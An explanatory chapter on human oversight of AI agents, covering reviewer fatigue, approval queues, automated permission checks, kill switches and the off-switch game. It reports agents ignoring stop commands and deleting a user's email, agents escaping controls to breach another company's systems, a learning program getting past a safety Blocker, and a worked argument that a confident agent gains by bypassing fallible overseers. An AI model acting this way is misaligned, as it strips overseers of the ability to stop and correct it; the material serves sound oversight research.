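Even an overseer who starts out better than the system may not stay that way. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the current situation. Designers have also automated the routine cases on which operators used to learn. Operators are therefore least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

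Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies that found weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and a poorer ability to recognise abnormal cases among AI users. They are particularly concerned about beginners, who may never acquire the skill. A bookkeeper who matched invoices by hand for ten years has seen several forgeries and knows what a change of bank usually looks like, but her successor, who has only ever approved the agent's work, lacks that experience.

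The evidence for this is still limited. Some of it is self-reported, and one experiment found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity isn't a measure of how well people catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise one step in a long plan. This difference makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

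How much losing a skill matters depends on the overseer's job. If her job is to call the supplier, she can forget how to match invoices without much harm. But she still needs that skill, even though she no longer uses it, if she has to take over when the agent breaks down or judge whether its accounts are correct.

The overseer and the system could also form a feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' approvals. An overseer who can no longer check the substance may approve whatever reads well, and a model trained on her approvals would learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Its errors would then become harder to spot as she got worse at spotting them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it in a deployed system.

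They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their skills. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and sending overseers who miss them for a break or more training. Neely proposes the same test for any executive who relies on human review as a control.

A few trials give only a rough estimate of how often a person catches errors. If a company plants 20 forged invoices and its bookkeeper catches 8, her true hit rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The company also has to count how many genuine invoices she rejects, because a bookkeeper who rejected every invoice would catch all 20 forgeries.

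## How many actions can one person supervise?

Planting forged invoices measures how well the bookkeeper judges the invoices she reads, but not how many she can read in a day with the same care. An agent can propose payments much faster than she can check them. When too many requests arrive, she can let them wait or spend less time on each. Requests from a fleet of driverless taxis have had to wait, and people who use AI agents to write software have spent less time on each request.

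### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes on average to decide on a request, so she can clear 30 an hour. Requests can back up even if only 29 arrive each hour, because they don't arrive at even intervals and some take much longer than others. While she works on a hard one, more pile up behind it, and she can't use earlier idle minutes to catch up.

The simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, gives this formula:

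mean time to an answer = 1 hour ÷ (requests she can clear in an hour − requests that arrive in an hour)

The result includes both the wait and the review. The table's last column shows how often she would answer within 30 minutes, the time the bank in the earlier example allowed for recalling a transfer.

| Requests an hour | Share of her time she is busy | Mean time to an answer | Answered within 30 minutes |
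|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 99% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 78% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 39% |

Going from 27 requests an hour to 29 adds about 7% to the supervisor's workload and triples the wait for an answer. If each agent sends three requests an hour, she can supervise six or seven agents and answer in about six minutes. With nine agents, the wait is 20 minutes. With ten, requests arrive as fast as she can clear them, and the queue keeps growing for as long as that rate continues.

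A supervisor who is idle for a third of the day can answer quickly because she has that spare time. If her manager fills it by giving her more agents, they will wait longer for her answers.

Reviewers can answer requests much sooner if they share one queue. Ten reviewers sharing 270 requests an hour are each as busy as one reviewer handling 27 alone, but the mean time to an answer drops from 20 minutes to a little over three. A new request waits only if all ten are busy, and the first reviewer to finish takes the next request in the queue. This advantage depends on the requests being unrelated, so that a rush from one agent coincides with a lull from another.

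She can also clear the queue by hurrying. If she spends one minute on each request instead of two, the mean time to an answer at 29 requests an hour drops from an hour to about two minutes. But she would probably save that minute by not calling the supplier. A company that tracks only response times would see the faster answers as an improvement.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added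 to the congestion.

The people who answer these requests don't drive the cars or watch them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43. That month, the US senator Edward Markey asked several companies how they used such staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck whose request goes unanswered will carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that an answer normally takes seconds, that the cars resolve most of their questions before it arrives, and that it plans staffing using data on requests by city and time of day. One person may be enough for 43 cars if few of them need help at the same time.

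Waymo (2026) describes the power cut in a filing to a California regulator. The first lights failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops were due to traffic rather than dark lights.

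SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure seems to be a count of stops, because there were only 829 cars. SFCTA lists at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. It also says at least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

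City staff who tried to get the cars moved then faced a second queue, on Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its hotline responses.

The total amount of work may not have been large. If all 7,000 crossings had each needed 20 seconds of someone's time (an invented but plausible figure), the work would have taken about 39 hours, which four people could have done between noon and 11 pm. But many of the requests arrived together. Ten reviewers sharing a queue rely on some agents being quiet while others are busy. A power cut makes every car in the district send the same request at once, so staffing for an ordinary Saturday isn't enough.

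Waymo says it introduced the confirmations early on "out of an abundance of caution". They would have been valuable if people often told a car to stay put when it was about to go. Markey asked the companies how often their staff step in, but Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven that replied disclosed it. Without that figure, nobody outside Waymo can judge whether any collisions the confirmations prevented outweigh their part in delaying the ambulance.

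Waymo has since added an alert to tell staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that the cars there need fewer confirmations. One decision about the region then replaces hundreds about single junctions, which shortens the queue more than a few extra staff would.

The case also shows that a system with a human in the loop needs a safe way to wait for a response. An invoice can sit in a queue overnight and Aurora's truck can pull off the road, but a car that stops at a junction obstructs traffic while it waits.

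### A program that learns from the reviewer

Instead of hiring more reviewers, an organisation can try to train a program to imitate a reviewer's decisions and take over the reviewing. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this with programs that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Such a program normally learns to avoid a mistake only after making it, which is unacceptable if a single mistake can do irreversible harm.

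In the experiment, a person watched a slowed-down game frame by frame for about four and a half hours. Whenever the program was about to do something the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person blocked the move, a safe one replaced it, and the program lost points. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. The Blocker took over from the person, and the game ran at normal speed.

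This worked in two of the three games. In *Pong*, a simple version of table tennis, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. The programs learned to play both games well without causing a catastrophe. The Blocker for *Pong* even stopped a program that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

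The third game was *Road Runner*, in which a bird runs away from a coyote, and the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of that level and can earn more points there than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to run along the very top of the screen to the corner and get caught there. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise this as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level of a program with no supervision. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to one fiftieth of the unsupervised level.

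Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human labour the method needs:

time spent watching = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For *Pong*, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. It took so little time because the untrained program kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one in about 100,000 observations. If the person had started with a program that already avoided catastrophes this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year.

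The better a system gets, the longer someone has to watch it to see it fail. If one invoice in 2,000 is forged, a bookkeeper who spends two minutes on each needs 8,000 hours, or more than four working years, to see 120 forgeries.

Newer automated checks avoid most of this labour because a language model can apply written rules without first learning from one reviewer's decisions. But the problem with *Road Runner* remains. A system that is free to keep trying may eventually find something the check doesn't recognise, even if nobody designed it to get around the check.

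### One dangerous command among many prompts

People who use AI agents to write software also handle a queue of permission prompts, and the agent waits at each one until the user answers. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, the user is both the overseer and the person who wants the job finished, so every careful check delays the user's own work. After many prompts, users often develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

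*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this so far. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

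The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The testers therefore added almost nothing to the check. They caught 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The 5% figure comes from six cases, but it fits the nuclear guidance's warning that second chances to catch a mistake are never independent of the first.

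The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they make up more of the later results. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts that spread the work across several people. If the testers are typical, these measures could at best bring people back to 17%, which still means missing about five out of six dangerous commands.

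Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is only weak evidence that they review carelessly, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently able to say no, but they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Neither rate measures how carefully people read the requests, but the experiment with the testers does, because the right answer was known.

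The study has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, since it reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command couldn't delete anything they cared about. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably check commands more carefully. The published account doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers refused, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

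### How developers treat prompts in their own work

Developers seem to approve actions without close review even on real projects, where they have something to lose. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or sends a password somewhere may leave no trace in the code.

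Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. For six of the seven types of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than other developers did. The percentages are rough because the developers reported their own behavior and the sample wasn't representative.

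The survey also found that developers who inspected "diffs", line-by-line displays of code changes, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Many permission prompts lack that kind of detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, traces 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

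Another 80 of those reports involved users who had let the agent act without asking. They accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that almost half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Most of these rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions against taking repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver.

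This pressure makes prompts a poor long-term safeguard, even if they work at first. A company that relies on them should check how many of its staff still see them.

### Fewer prompts in plainer words

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions it proposed went beyond the job, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

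The contrast with 13.6% probably has several causes. Yan's prompts described only 18 actions, each in plain language, and more than a third were out of bounds, so people who paid attention found something to refuse every minute or so. Approving a lounge pass is also partly a matter of taste, while the command in Anthropic's study was plainly dangerous, which ought to have made it easier to refuse.

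As with the doctor who reviewed scans, false alarms matter more when errors are rare. Yan's participants also refused about 6% of the actions that the job required. With 11 good actions and 7 bad ones, these mistakes mattered little, since each person stopped an average of about four bad actions during the day and refused only 0.6 good ones. If only one action in a thousand were bad, people with the same rates would refuse about a hundred good actions for every bad one they stopped. Because their refusals would nearly always be mistakes, they would soon learn to click "approve".

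Yan tested whether people do better when an automated check handles the easy cases. For a second group of 44 people, a language model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. The session was too short to cause much fatigue, so the check might still help over a working day. But the result suggests that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough if people find the remaining requests reasonable.

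A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them for approval. The share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who reviewed every action one by one. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference is less certain.

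### An automated check in place of the prompt

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having a language model do most of the approving, as described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Some actions run without a check, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, where the user can reverse the edit. The model checks nearly everything else before it runs.

The check has two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. It flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. If the first stage flags an action, the model reasons step by step in the second stage before it decides. The second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%, but it also released some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

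Anthropic tested the two-stage check on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something its user hadn't authorised. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full check could be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, the full check missed 5.7%.

The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the decision. It also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of web pages, because an attacker may have hidden instructions there. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem of the bookkeeper who sees only the agent's summary, but it also removes information the check sometimes needs. If the agent cancels a job that the user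 never named, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person can make this mistake too, though the user knows what they meant.

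When the check blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job, so most false alarms don't reach a person. This behavior also resembles *Road Runner*, where a program kept trying until it got past the Blocker. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for other paths after a refusal, which can feel like overreach if the user objected to the whole idea and not just to one command. Anthropic instructs Claude to find a safer approach and not to work around the block, and the system lets the user decide after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

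*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a different check, which the coding-tool company Cursor uses by default for new users. This check can open files before allowing or blocking an action, so it can examine what a script would do. That addresses the problem of the uninformative setup script, but it may also expose the check to text an attacker has put in the file. The check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations.

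By August 2026 Anthropic had more evidence for auto mode, of varying strength. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and a model graded the sessions, so auto mode's check may not account for the whole difference. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check for two weeks, and Anthropic's improvements then reduced the check's miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. In a third test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Fewer than one in a thousand succeeded even with permission checks switched off, so this result is mostly due to the models rather than the check.

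According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November 2026, with exceptions that include a configuration for health data. Most new Claude Code users will therefore see few permission prompts unless they ask for them.

### What is left for the person

An automated check solves the queue problem. Suppose a company runs 20 agents that each take 100 actions an hour, and one action in a thousand is dangerous. At two minutes per action, the company would need 67 reviewers working without a pause to review everything. A check with Anthropic's March error rates would block about eight harmless actions and one or two dangerous ones each hour. Even if every blocked action went to a person, a single reviewer could answer in about three minutes on average.

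But the check would miss 17% of dangerous actions. At two an hour, one would get through about every three hours. Reviewers who caught 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would let through about five times as many. The check is better, but still not good enough if a single missed action can close the company. If the company doubles the number of agents, twice as many dangerous actions get through, even though the check is as accurate as before. A limit on what the agents can do, such as the cap on payments, doesn't weaken as agents are added.

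Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a company's customers depend on. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The finding that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands is compatible with this advice if, unlike the testers, the reviewers get only a few requests a day, have time to look into each one and know that this is their job.

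That is a reasonable hope, but neither Anthropic's study nor Yan's tested it. Yan's participants had few prompts and still approved about half of what they should have refused. A company that reserves its reviewers for the most serious changes should therefore plant a dangerous one now and then, as the bookkeeper's employer does with forged invoices. It should also track how long reviews take. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when review times shrink but the approval rate stays the same, it is a sign that attention is waning. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start acting to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a request open for two minutes before they click.

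## Can a running AI agent be stopped?

Even careful reviewers need a working way to stop an AI agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, noticed and understood her AI agent's mistake and reacted within minutes, but she couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

### The inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes messages through chat apps. After weeks of good results on a small test inbox, she connected it to her real one. According to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including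 one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

Yue ran to the computer, and the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were lost.

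Yue blamed compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a conversation approaches this limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary and keeps recent ones intact. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it. A big inbox fills the window quickly, and if the summary left out the order to wait, the model still had its task but no instruction to hold off. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records this explanation as Yue's own reconstruction. If she is right, the weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

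The stop messages probably failed because the software passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. Compaction doesn't explain the failure, since the messages were recent. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added more phrases to the list that its software treats as commands to abort, including "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that". A phrase works only if it is the whole message, so "stop, those are my tax records" may still go to the model as conversation.

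### An instruction is not a control

Yue's agent could delete mail without her approval, and the only safeguard was a sentence in its context telling it not to. By the strict definition, she therefore didn't have a human in the loop, although she thought she did. A control outside the agent doesn't depend on the model receiving an instruction, interpreting it as the user meant it and following it. If Yue had given the agent a login that could read and label mail but not delete it, its attempts to delete mail after the instruction was lost would only have produced a few error messages.

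OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* gives an example similar to the invoice agent. If conventional software comes across a subscription renewal while processing an approved invoice, it stops because the renewal is outside its rules. An agent may infer that the renewal helps with the task and try to pay for it. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and putting approval behind an independent boundary. For the bookkeeper, this means the bank holds the payment until she approves it, whatever the agent has inferred.

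Instructions are still useful, because no permission system can express "don't annoy the suppliers". But a company should assume that the agent will one day lose or misread an instruction, and decide in advance how much damage to allow when that happens.

### What a working stop needs

The stop signal has to reach something that can halt the agent without the model's cooperation, such as the software that runs the model or the computer that software runs on. It also has to work from wherever the overseer is. Yue could bypass the model only at the computer itself, so the time she needed to intervene included running to it. If an agent deletes one email a second, it deletes 60 while the overseer spends a minute getting to the computer.

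Somebody also needs the authority to stop the system without first having to persuade others, which Knight Capital's technicians lacked. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. When a monitor flags apparently dangerous activity by an agent, responders must now pause that activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Responders who are still unsure must therefore pause the agent, whereas Knight kept trading while its staff were unsure. Thirty minutes would have been enough at Hugging Face, if OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It is far too long when an agent is emptying an inbox, and OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully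 automatic for severe problems.

Stopping one agent may not be enough, because agents can start subagents, further agents that each take on part of the job. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* gives default limits of five active subagents per session and five levels of subagents, which in theory allows 3,905 subagents below a single agent. Typing "/stop" in the chat halts the session's work, clears its queue and cancels the active subagents at every level. But commands that an agent deliberately started in the background can keep running. One kind of abort request, which other programs can send, doesn't reach the subagents unless it specifies a particular run. OpenClaw reports how many subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and it treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. This is much better than only reporting "stopped", because the overseer knows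 whether she has finished stopping the subagents.

A stopped agent can also restart. In the system described in Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, an abort immediately kills a subagent and everything below it, but the subagent restarts the next time its parent calls it. Callahan's *Kill switches for autonomous AI agents* explains why no single measure is enough. Cutting off the model doesn't stop scripts that the agent has already started. Killing the process may leave a retry waiting in a queue, and withdrawing credentials doesn't stop work on the local machine.

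Withdrawing credentials is still the most useful measure when the harm happens on someone else's system, such as the bank's. Agents usually log in with tokens, digital passes that expire after a set time. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, uses the term "kill switch" for a manual procedure in which an administrator disables three separate components. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire or the administrator revokes them. If the invoice agent's token lasts an hour and isn't revoked, the agent can keep making payments for up to an hour after the procedure. With the cap of 500 euros an hour, that costs the company at most 500 euros. NHI Management Group advises companies to also revoke the agent's right to refresh its tokens and to clear any queued jobs that could resume later.

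Stopping an agent can leave work half done. Suppose the agent sends a payment and the bookkeeper halts it before it records the payment in the accounts. The bill still looks unpaid, so somebody pays it again. NHI Management Group warns that stopping an agent on which a business depends can cause a new incident, and suggests narrowing its access in stages. The bookkeeper could take away the agent's right to pay while letting it finish its records. This keeps a faulty agent partly running, so it suits a sloppy agent better than one an attacker may have hijacked. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets the operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. People will probably hesitate less to use a stop that doesn't shut everything down.

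Even a well-designed stop function can break without anyone noticing. Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, points out that companies use most of their other controls constantly, so faults show up within days, while a kill switch sits unused as the software around it changes. The remedy is a drill like those at nuclear plants, in which the company stops a working agent that has subagents and queued payments, then checks with the bank that no more payments arrive. The drill is worth running even where the law already requires a stop function.

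### What a stop cannot undo

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo the ones it has already taken. If the agent deleted emails, they may be recoverable for a few weeks, but nobody can unsend an email that a customer has read. People may also have acted on what the agent told them. For example, a supplier who received a mistaken order may already have spent money making the goods.

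For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to classify almost a million tool calls (single actions) by agents that customers had built on Claude. About 0.8% of them appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions an hour would do something irreversible every 75 minutes on average. The rate varies widely with the type of work, however. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test and revise most work before they release it, while an agent that answers customers' emails may do little that anyone can reverse.

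The 0.8% is a rough estimate. Claude judged each call from its immediate context, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying data. They also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the financial trades and data thefts in the sample may have been tests. The figure also counts all actions equally, whether they are polite replies or leaks of customer databases.

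### How often people interrupt

The same study measured how often people interrupt Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude work without any approval more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50.

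Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed (on the loop). The data fit this conclusion, but most interruptions don't look like emergency stops, and none of the five most common reasons for them was clearly about preventing damage. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and users had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

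A higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean better supervision either. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions people missed or how late they caught the others, so it can't show whether they intervene in time. Half of all turns last about 45 seconds or less, so many mistakes are probably complete before anyone could react.

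Agents also pause by themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the data. These pauses help because the overseer doesn't have to notice anything. But an agent only pauses when it registers something in the task as uncertain, so one that accepts a forged invoice as genuine has no reason to ask about it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and only 11% of its pauses were to get approval before an action.

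All of this comes from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before Claude Code began replacing most permission prompts with an automated check.

### The off-switch game

As far as anyone knows, Yue's agent kept running because of how its software handled her messages. A more capable agent might be able to disable its own stop mechanism, and almost any goal could give it a reason to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that an agent can't finish its task once it is switched off.

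Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In their model, a robot can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. The human knows whether the action would be good for her.

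Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so the robot would do better to switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it asks her first and she never makes mistakes, she allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by letting her switch it off, because it learns from her decision whether the action is good.

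Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad:

value of asking = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This falls to zero at e = 6 ÷ 14, or about 43%. Above that, the robot serves her better by doing nothing than by asking. The next table repeats the calculation for robots more confident that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting blindly | Value of asking a perfect overseer | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
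|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

From the second row down, acting without asking is worth more than doing nothing, so it becomes the robot's alternative to asking. A robot that is 99% sure should bypass an overseer who is wrong more than 2% of the time, and one that is completely sure should bypass anyone who is ever wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. They also give an example where ignoring the human is plainly right. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

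Real overseers can fall below the threshold. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if they had never refused a good command, having them review the 60% action would be worth 6 − 0.4 × 20 × 0.864, or about −0.9, so the robot should do nothing rather than ask them. This example is harsher than the paper's own model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake.

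### Where the game's assumptions fail

The result depends on the robot having the human's benefit as its goal, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. An agent whose goal is to pay as many invoices as possible learns nothing useful from the bookkeeper's veto, because a payment adds the same number of invoices to the total whether or not she approves. Uncertainty about its goal would help only if her decisions were evidence about that goal.

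The model also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers the case where the human knows less than the agent. If the invoice agent has read a supplier's letter that the bookkeeper hasn't seen, she may veto the action only because she lacks that information. The agent then has some reason to go ahead, which is reasonable if the letter is real but disastrous if it is the forgery.

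Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide alone. Learning also makes the robot more certain, so it tolerates fewer human mistakes, as the lower rows of the table show. Designers can't solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is not very useful.

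The original game has one decision, but an agent makes hundreds. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to many steps, and at each step the agent either acts or asks the human. In this version, the incentive to ask comes from rewards the agent has learned rather than from uncertainty about the human's wishes, so that incentive is only as dependable as the training that produced it.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

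An agent that is still learning may come to avoid interruptions even if it has no concept of an off switch. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside and 1 point for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone shuts the robot down and carries it in to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn only 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

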